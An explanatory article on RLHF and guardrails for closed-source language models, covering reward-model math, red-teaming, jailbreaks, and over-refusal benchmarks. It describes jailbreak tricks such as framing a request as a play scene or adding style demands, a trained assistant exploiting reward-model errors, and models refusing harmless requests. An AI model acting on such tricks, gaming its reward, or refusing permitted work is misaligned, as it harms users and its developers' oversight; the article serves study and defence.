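# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety method, and why closed-source language models also need guardrails

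## Where safety can be added to a closed-source model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The developer trains a separate reward model to score answers as human raters would, then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. Companies use RLHF to make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes it as one of the earliest and most widely adopted ways to keep a model's behaviour within bounds.

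Most of the leading assistants run on closed-source models, which the developer keeps on its own computers and everyone else uses through a hosted service. From about 2023, developers of these models began using guardrails in addition to training. A guardrail is a safeguard outside the trained model that checks its inputs or outputs and can block, change or reroute them. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this change to the new models' size, complexity and closed-source nature. Researchers had improved earlier, smaller models by altering their architecture or training. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that to ChatGPT, so the field turned to methods that work on a finished model without access to its internals. These methods are used alongside RLHF and in-context training, which shapes a model's behaviour with instructions or examples in the text it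 receives.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a supermarket chain runs an assistant on its website, and a customer asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The assistant runs on a language model that the chain pays a developer to use. This makes the chain a deployer, meaning a company that builds a product on a model without access to the model itself.

The developer's work began many months earlier. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of a text. In pretraining, the developer sets these numbers by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece across an enormous collection of writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the sources of this writing as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and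 text that other models generated. The company cleaned the collection by removing duplicates and sorting documents with classifiers, which are models that assign text to categories such as harmful and harmless.

After pretraining, a model continues text but doesn't consistently answer questions, much less decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both by further changing the same weights, through RLHF and related methods. Anthropic hires crowd workers for part of this work. They choose between answers, rate how safe the answers are and try to provoke bad ones. After post-training, the weights don't change until the developer releases a new version.

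The supermarket's software places the customer's question inside a longer text, the prompt, and sends it from the website to the developer's hosted service. The prompt starts with a system prompt, which the customer normally doesn't see. It tells the model to answer questions about household products, keep answers short, and send anyone who has swallowed something to the poison helpline. Any earlier messages come next, followed by the question. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, the service picks a piece and adds it to the end, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The system prompt influences every step but doesn't change the weights, so if the supermarket deletes it, the model behaves as it did before.

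The service can run a guardrail on the prompt before the model processes it, on the answer as the model generates it, or on both. If the guardrail flags something, the service may withhold the answer, replace it with a warning, or send the request to a different model. Otherwise, the customer receives the model's answer.

### Who can change what

Safety can be added to a closed-source model in the weights, in the prompt or around the model. Ramnauth and colleagues use more categories, with separate entries for methods that intervene in word choice during generation, frameworks that combine several checks in one application, and controls on a model's use of outside tools. The three-part division is more useful for a closed-source model because it reflects what each party can access.

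These limits change when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

| Place | Kind of model | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Closed-source | Yes, at any time | No | No |
| | Open-weight | Only before release | Yes | Yes, on their own copy |
| In the prompt | Closed-source | Yes, in its own products | Yes, through the system prompt | Only through their own messages |
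| | Open-weight | Only where it hosts the model itself | Yes | The whole prompt, on their own copy |
| Around the model | Closed-source | Yes, for all traffic | Yes, around its own product | No |
| | Open-weight | Only where it hosts the model itself | Yes | Can add or remove filters on their own copy |

A deployer of a closed-source model can add some safety measures, within limits set by the developer. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for companies that build on Google's hosted models, describes these limits. The default model and one set of filters are fixed, so the deployer cannot retrain the model or switch off those filters. The deployer can write system instructions, set thresholds on further filters for common types of harm, and use Google's Gemini model as an additional filter for cases that need more context. The supermarket could therefore make its assistant stricter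 about abusive language than Google requires.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of a hosted model can keep adjusting it after release by updating its weights, changing its system prompts and moderating its output. The paper argues that the developer of an open-weight model can build in safety only during pretraining and fine-tuning, because after release the developer controls nothing between the model and the user. This limit applies less strictly to deployers. A supermarket that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can put a published classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard in front of it, though a person who downloads the same weights can leave the classifier out.

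### Four terms for what goes wrong

Safety measures can fail in two ways: by allowing harmful help or by blocking harmless help. Two of the terms below apply to each kind of failure.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse or its deployer configured it to refuse. For example, a school might set up a homework tutor to give hints but not full solutions, and a pupil might get the solution by presenting the exercise as a scene in a play. If the same trick works on most exercises in the textbook, it is a universal jailbreak.

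The attack success rate is the share of hostile attempts that obtain the forbidden help. If the pupils make 200 attempts and get 14 finished solutions, the rate is 7%. Developers often publish the refusal rate instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that was not refused counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%. The real rates could be lower, since an answer may comply and still be useless. They also apply only to that set of attacks, and a more inventive attacker might succeed more often.

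Over-refusal occurs when a trained model refuses a harmless request. The supermarket's assistant over-refuses if it declines to answer the question about cleaning products because the subject involves poisonous fumes. To measure over-refusal, Anthropic asked its models benign questions on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and counted the refusals. Fable 5.1 refused none of the questions when run without a system prompt.

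A false positive occurs when a guardrail flags a harmless exchange. With the cleaning question, the model would have answered properly, but a classifier reacted to the mention of bleach and gas, and the service blocked the reply. To the customer, this can look the same as over-refusal. Fixing over-refusal requires changing the model or its prompt, while fixing a false positive requires a better classifier or a higher threshold for blocking.

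False positives are common enough to affect products. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had tuned the guardrails conservatively and said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken blocks. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If the company judged correctly, most of the requests the filter had been blocking were ordinary biology. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can help an attacker as well as a doctor.

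### Toxicity filters before chatbots

Both kinds of error are older than chat assistants. In the late 2010s, news sites filtered their readers' comments with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw. It scores a text from 0 to 1 by how likely people are to find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) names *The New York Times* among the classifier's users and describes its best-known fault. Words such as "woman" and "gay" appeared so often in the abusive comments of the training data that the classifier treated the words themselves as signs of abuse, so the filters removed not only insults but also harmless comments by people who mentioned their own identity.

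In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the same classifier to test language models. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had each model continue every opening 25 times, and counted how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, this happened with 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the inoffensive ones. They then tried ways to reduce toxicity in GPT-2, its smaller predecessor. A list of banned words lowered the figure for inoffensive openings only from 48% to 43%, while further pretraining on non-toxic text, which changes the weights, lowered it to 23%.

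A year later, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind compared filtering the training data with filtering the output, and then combined the two. Their paper, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), used a model with 1.4 billion weights and the same kind of test. To filter the data, they removed every training document that Perspective API scored above a threshold and trained the model from scratch. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. To filter the output, they had the unaltered model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly clean, or the least toxic of the four if none passed.

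| Share of openings with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Inoffensive openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both together | 1% | 8% |

The output filter did better than the data filter here, and the combination did better than either. However, a classifier measured the toxicity. After strong filtering, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained, so the last few points of improvement may mean little.

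Welbl and colleagues also found that the filtered models became worse at producing text about marginalized groups, including friendly text, and at handling their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) likewise reports that output quality fell when the prompt was in African American English, because the toxicity datasets behind the filters tended to associate that dialect with abuse. The training collection that Welbl and colleagues started from had already been filtered more crudely, by excluding every document that contained any word from a list of obscenities. Such a filter can remove harmless text. When Arnett and colleagues later looked up a word of this sort in a set of historical newspapers, every instance referred to a female dog or another animal.

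### All three places in one product

The hosted frontier models of 2026 combine these methods, now to prevent help with weapons and cyberattacks as well as rude language. Anthropic's documentation of Fable 5.1 covers all three places. Post-training shaped the model's weights to fit a written statement of values that the company calls a constitution. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it did so for 99.53%, but over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34%. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failing responses discouraged drug use but included some practical detail.

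Those tests left out the outermost layer, the guardrails. For cybersecurity, the guardrails work in two stages. A probe, which is a lightweight detector that runs on the model's internal computations, screens all traffic. Anything it flags goes to a separate classifier model, which helps decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then handles blocked requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, although the underlying model is far more capable at them. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser guardrails, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

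OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra against misuse by training it to refuse unsafe requests, running classifiers around it, and searching for abuse afterward. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also added a monitor, which takes significant computing power, to check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized steps whenever it uses outside tools. The company warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cybersecurity defense. When the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In a deployer's product that uses the model through the API, the task stops.

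## Training a model to refuse with human feedback

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted software to learn tasks that people can recognize but can't easily define, such as a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of the software's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, so it could score any behaviour. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the software by trial and error to raise that score.

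The method needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and most tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of comparisons. The backflip needed about an hour. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the software did, but they had to keep judging throughout training because fresh comparisons stopped the software from exploiting errors in the learned score.

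A safe answer, like a backflip, is easier to judge than to define. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to someone who wants help with a fraud, but most people can pick the better of two replies. Developers of language models therefore adopted the method of training on human comparisons and added further steps.

### A labelling policy and demonstrations

Raters need to know what "better" means, so the developer starts by writing a policy for them. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes the policy Meta used for its open-weight model of the same name. It grouped dangerous requests into illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice, for example on medicine or money. A good answer would deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible, so a bare refusal would fall short.

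Annotators next wrote difficult prompts and the answers they wanted to see. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model to predict these demonstrations, just as it earlier learned to predict text from the internet. Meta used 27,540 demonstrations, only a few thousand of them for safety. The model soon wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, and Meta relied on comparisons between answers from then on. The general reason, according to Touvron and colleagues, is that a model that imitates demonstrations can't write better than the best annotator, but people can judge answers they could not have written themselves.

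OpenAI had followed the same order a year earlier, when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they note that the resulting model reflects the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general.

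### Comparisons

The developer now has the model write several answers to the same prompt and asks a person to choose between them. One of Meta's examples is a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of Llama 2 wrote a plausible letter from a robbed traveller, and the final version declined. Between the two versions, annotators repeatedly compared pairs of answers to similar requests and marked the safer one.

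Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-step scale, and whether each answer was safe. Meta left out the cases in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In 18% of the remaining safety comparisons only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. When both answers were unsafe, the annotator chose the less bad one, so the pair contains information about degrees of harm but no example of a safe reply.

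OpenAI collected its comparisons faster by having contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt at once. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts.

People disagree about these choices fairly often. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs. Anthropic had selected the workers for the quality of their writing and had not screened them for agreement. Such disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be.

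### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next piece of text with one that produces a single number, the score. Training then adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

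Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the answer the rater rejected. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

This is the loss for the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. In RLHF, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other.

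Suppose the reward model scores a refusal of the scam request 2 points above the finished email. It then predicts that a rater will prefer the refusal with probability $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%. Before averaging, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the rater does prefer the refusal and 2.13 if the rater prefers the email. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. A gap of 4 points corresponds to a probability of 98%. The probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

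Reward models predict people's choices much better when one answer is clearly better than when the two are close. Meta's safety reward model picked the annotator's choice in 94% of the test pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and in 55% of the pairs where the difference was negligible. OpenAI tested whether its reward models had learned only the tastes of particular contractors. The models predicted 72% of the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on and 70% of the choices of other contractors.

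### Optimizing the model against the score

With a reward model in place, the developer no longer needs a person to judge every answer. Training changes the language model's weights to maximize this objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability before this stage began. $D$ now stands for the collection of prompts. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's own answers. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new model's answers.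 This divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, training could drive the model toward odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization for this stage. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm slightly raises the probability of answers that scored well. OpenAI found that InstructGPT became worse at some standard language tests during this training, and recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in pretraining text. Meta also used a simpler technique, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the one with the highest score.

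The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y'\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Solving this equation for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for each prompt $x$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, the model in training. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective is highest there.

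### A worked example

Suppose the model can only write the scam email or refuse, and before this stage it writes the email 90% of the time. The odds of compliance are then 9 to 1. If the refusal scores higher by a gap $\Delta$, the formula divides these odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table uses $\beta = 0.5$.

| Original compliance | Original odds | Reward gap | Odds divided by | Compliance after training |
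|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2 | 55 | 14% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 25% |

Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 squares the divisor, which cuts compliance from about one request in seven to one in three hundred. The last row shows what can happen when someone words the same request unusually. If the original model would have complied with that wording 99.9% of the time, the same training leaves compliance at about 25%, because the odds fall by the same factor but start much higher.

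This example assumes that the reward model still scores the unusual prompt correctly and that training reaches the optimum, but in practice training stops well short of it. Anthropic set $\beta$ to 0.001 and Meta to 0.005 or 0.01, and with values this small the formula would leave almost no compliance even when the reward gap is modest. The divergence in Anthropic's training usually stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have dropped it. Meta ran this stage for only 200 to 400 rounds and decided when to stop by testing on separate prompts. The length of training probably restrained these models more than $\beta$ did, and the 0.5 in the example is best read as representing both.

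A reward model that wrongly scores responses to the unusual prompt would do more damage. If it scored the email and the refusal equally, compliance would stay at 99.9%, and if it scored the email higher, compliance would rise further. Bai and colleagues found such errors in their own reward model. It gave a much higher score to a fluent answer about American presidential elections that contained subtle errors than to one in which the writer admitted not knowing. Humans had written both answers, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the errors arose because the reward model's training data contained only answers written by language models. They also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the two to train an assistant. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training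 gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit its errors.

Even if both assumptions hold, the formula divides the odds of compliance by a finite number, so they never reach zero. Ramnauth and colleagues write that such training provides statistical rather than formal guarantees. They add that the training data covers only scattered points in an effectively unlimited range of conversations.

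### Helpfulness against harmlessness

InstructGPT showed how strongly this procedure can change a model. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion weights. They preferred even a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

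The effect on safety was smaller. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, although it had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. RLHF makes a model more likely to give the kinds of responses raters prefer, so it learns to refuse only if raters prefer refusals to other responses.

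Anthropic made harmlessness an explicit target. Its crowd workers held two kinds of conversation with the model. In one, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to get harmful answers, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained the reward model to score the more harmful answer lower. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

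The judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. For example, a more useful plan for a robbery is also more harmful. A reward model trained on only one kind of judgement did worse than chance at predicting the other. A reward model trained on both could learn when to apply each standard, and larger models did this better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest reward model but by only 1.5% in their largest.

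Even with a good reward model, the assistant refused too much, because refusing is easier to learn than helping. To score well on a hostile prompt, it only had to recognize the prompt and decline. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's data collection made this worse, because workers continued each hostile conversation from the more harmful answer. The data therefore contained hardly any examples of a skilful response once a conversation had turned bad, such as explaining the problem and talking the user out of the plan. The researchers partly corrected the behaviour by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have raters choose the best answer instead of the worst.

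The finished assistant was still a clear improvement. Crowd workers found it much harder to provoke harmful answers from a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness than from one trained only for helpfulness, and they rated the combined model as very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaces part of the human feedback with feedback from a model, reports the same finding about Anthropic's earlier work. After the training, Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion weights kept or improved their results on most standard tests, while smaller ones got worse.

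Meta dealt with the conflict by training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety score applied if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below a threshold of 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score applied. A scam email would therefore earn no extra reward for being well written. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

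Touvron and colleagues also tested how the amount of safety data affects a model. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions with increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples. The safety scores improved markedly, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, but an average over ordinary requests can hide a conflict between safety and helpfulness in the few requests that look dangerous.

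### Red-teaming and further rounds

In red-teaming, a developer has people attack the model to find its weaknesses. Meta recruited more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and creative writing. They reported that early versions sometimes called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway, and that adding a demand about style or form often overcame a refusal. Meta used the conversations from each exercise as new training data, then had testers attack the next version.

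Meta measured progress by how many successful attacks each tester found per hour. For its model with 7 billion weights, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new version withstood 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise. Both figures reflect attacks by hired experts working in English over a few months, and a determined attacker may have more time or better ideas.

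The developer also has to keep collecting comparisons. As the model improves, it writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Meta collected new comparisons every week and trained five successive RLHF versions. Anthropic did something similar for about five weeks. In a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data, Anthropic's crowd workers preferred an assistant trained partly on comparisons from newer models to one trained only on comparisons from the oldest. Repeated training can also make a model worse at some tasks. Meta's third version became worse at writing rhymes, so the company added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

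For its final safety test, Meta had people rate answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. The 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave unsafe answers about as often as Falcon, a rival model. Falcon usually wrote only one or two sentences, and the raters found its answers much less helpful. A low rate of unsafe answers can therefore result from good judgement or from writing very little.

### How training produces over-refusal

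When Meta added safety data to Llama 2, the model refused more harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues measured this on ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Over-refusal rose on both sets. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts and a much larger share of the borderline ones. It had particular difficulty with words such as "bomb" that often occur in unsafe text.

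A training step that makes a model refuse one prompt also changes its response to similar prompts. This is useful when the similar prompt is also harmful, because nobody could write an example of every harmful request. But a harmless prompt can be just as similar in its wording, so the model may learn to refuse it too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks this process through the safety training of three small open-weight models. Two of them eventually resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts and the third more than 75%, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusal reached about 10% even for normal prompts.

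*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes refusals of harmless requests to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. If the openly harmful words are deleted from such an example, the remaining wording can still trigger a refusal. "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars" becomes "Write an email requesting 10,000 dollars", which a charity might ask for. The researchers examined models' internal computations and found that the harmless requests the models refused lay closer to these leftover phrases than the ones they answered did. The toxicity filters of the late 2010s had a similar fault when they treated the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

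*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models refuse harmless requests even when every example in their safety training is labeled correctly, and that existing remedies do little to explain why. Some of these remedies change the training, for example by first teaching the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. Others instead adjust the model's internal computations while it writes an answer.

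### Measuring over-refusal

Ordinary conversations contain too few over-refusals for an efficient test, so researchers write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 of these, written by hand. They cover ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech such as killing time, violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. A model could score perfectly on these by answering everything, so the test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, most of which differ from a safe one by only a few words. For example, a prompt about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

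The researchers read every answer themselves. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it both refused and helped, for example by warning against killing time at an airport and then suggesting ways to do it.

| Responses to the 250 safe prompts | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
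| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral 7B's near-perfect result in the third row means little, because without a safety prompt it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model. GPT-4 had the best balance. It refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, and its over-refusals were mostly about fictional characters, such as a request for James Bond's social security number. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violent words in a safe context such as a game. Meta dropped that system prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning a model reacts too strongly to particular words.

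The 38% is hundreds of times higher than the 0.05% that Meta measured on ordinary prompts. The figures are compatible because Röttger and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to trigger refusals. A typical user would rarely have seen a refusal of this kind, but someone who writes crime fiction or asks about video games might have seen one every day.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts correctly, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. They had a model with few safety restrictions produce harmful prompts and rewrite each into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the resulting 80,000 prompts, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. To test stronger models, the researchers selected about 1,000 prompts that at least three of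 the largest or newest models had refused.

Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Claude models were the safest and over-refused the most, while Mistral's models accepted most prompts of both kinds. The correlation describes the models of that time and doesn't prove that making a model safer must make it less helpful. Within most model families, newer versions over-refused less.

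The benchmark also depends on its judges. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the 80,000 prompts are actually harmful, but the share is probably higher among the hard prompts, since several strong models had refused each of them. The researchers tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge and dropped it because it called too many prompts unsafe. With a stricter judge, some refusals that now count as errors would have counted as correct.

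*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a classifier for harmful content can't be used to count refusals, because a needless refusal is safe text. Many studies instead search answers for typical phrases such as "I can't assist". Cui and colleagues found that this method came within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's judgement for the models they tested it on. It works less well for models that have not learned to refuse in standard phrases.

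Researchers have kept making the tests harder. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) enlarges XSTest to 580 prompts and adds multi-turn conversations, in which the model has to use earlier messages to recognise that a request is harmless. Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public test sets. The models answered nearly every prompt in the older over-refusal sets, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no over-refusals for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt.

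Jordan also repeated the prompts that a model had refused, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 of these prompts got a refusal in some of the four repetitions and an answer in others. A single run can therefore be misleading about how a model treats a borderline request. The provider's classifier blocked some requests before the model could answer or refuse them. Jordan recorded these blocks separately because nothing a user says later in the conversation can change them.

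## Replacing human raters with written rules, AI feedback and reasoning

In one of OpenAI's experiments, annotators ranked answers to people who had mentioned harming themselves. Some favoured answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that human raters fall back on their own assumptions where the instructions leave something open. The developer then has to pay for new labels. A change in the safety policy can also make old labels useless.

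From 2022 on, Anthropic and OpenAI replaced many of the human raters' labels with written rules that a model applies. They used four main methods, which treat borderline requests differently. Suppose a user asks, "Which household cleaners make poisonous gas when mixed, and how much of each would it take to fill a room?" The first half is a request for ordinary safety advice. The second half could come from a worried parent or a crime writer, but also from someone who wants to hurt people.

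### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* kept human labels for helpfulness but used none for harmlessness. Instead, Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them. One principle is to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. It would probably answer the whole cleaning question, including the amounts. The researchers then use one prewritten instruction to prompt the model to point out what is harmful or illegal in its answer, and another to prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful parts. The new version might name the products to keep apart and leave out the amounts. They ran four rounds of this on each of about 183,000 hostile prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. A model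 had written more than three quarters of the prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. In large models, skipping the critique step made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept the step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

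In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each hostile prompt. A feedback model reads both answers and one of the principles, then answers a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. The probabilities it gives to the two choices become the labels for training the reward model. If it gives one answer a probability of 80%, the reward model learns to predict 80%. This worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. The reward model also learns from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

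Crowd workers compared the finished assistant with one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both qualities. They rated the new one as more harmless, and it almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The ratings are relative, so they don't show what share of answers was unsafe or how many harmless requests the assistant refused. The comparison also favoured the new assistant because the researchers had told the workers to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless. The older assistant had learned from workers who had no such instruction. Better instructions to human raters might have achieved part of the improvement.

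Too much of this training made the assistant harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

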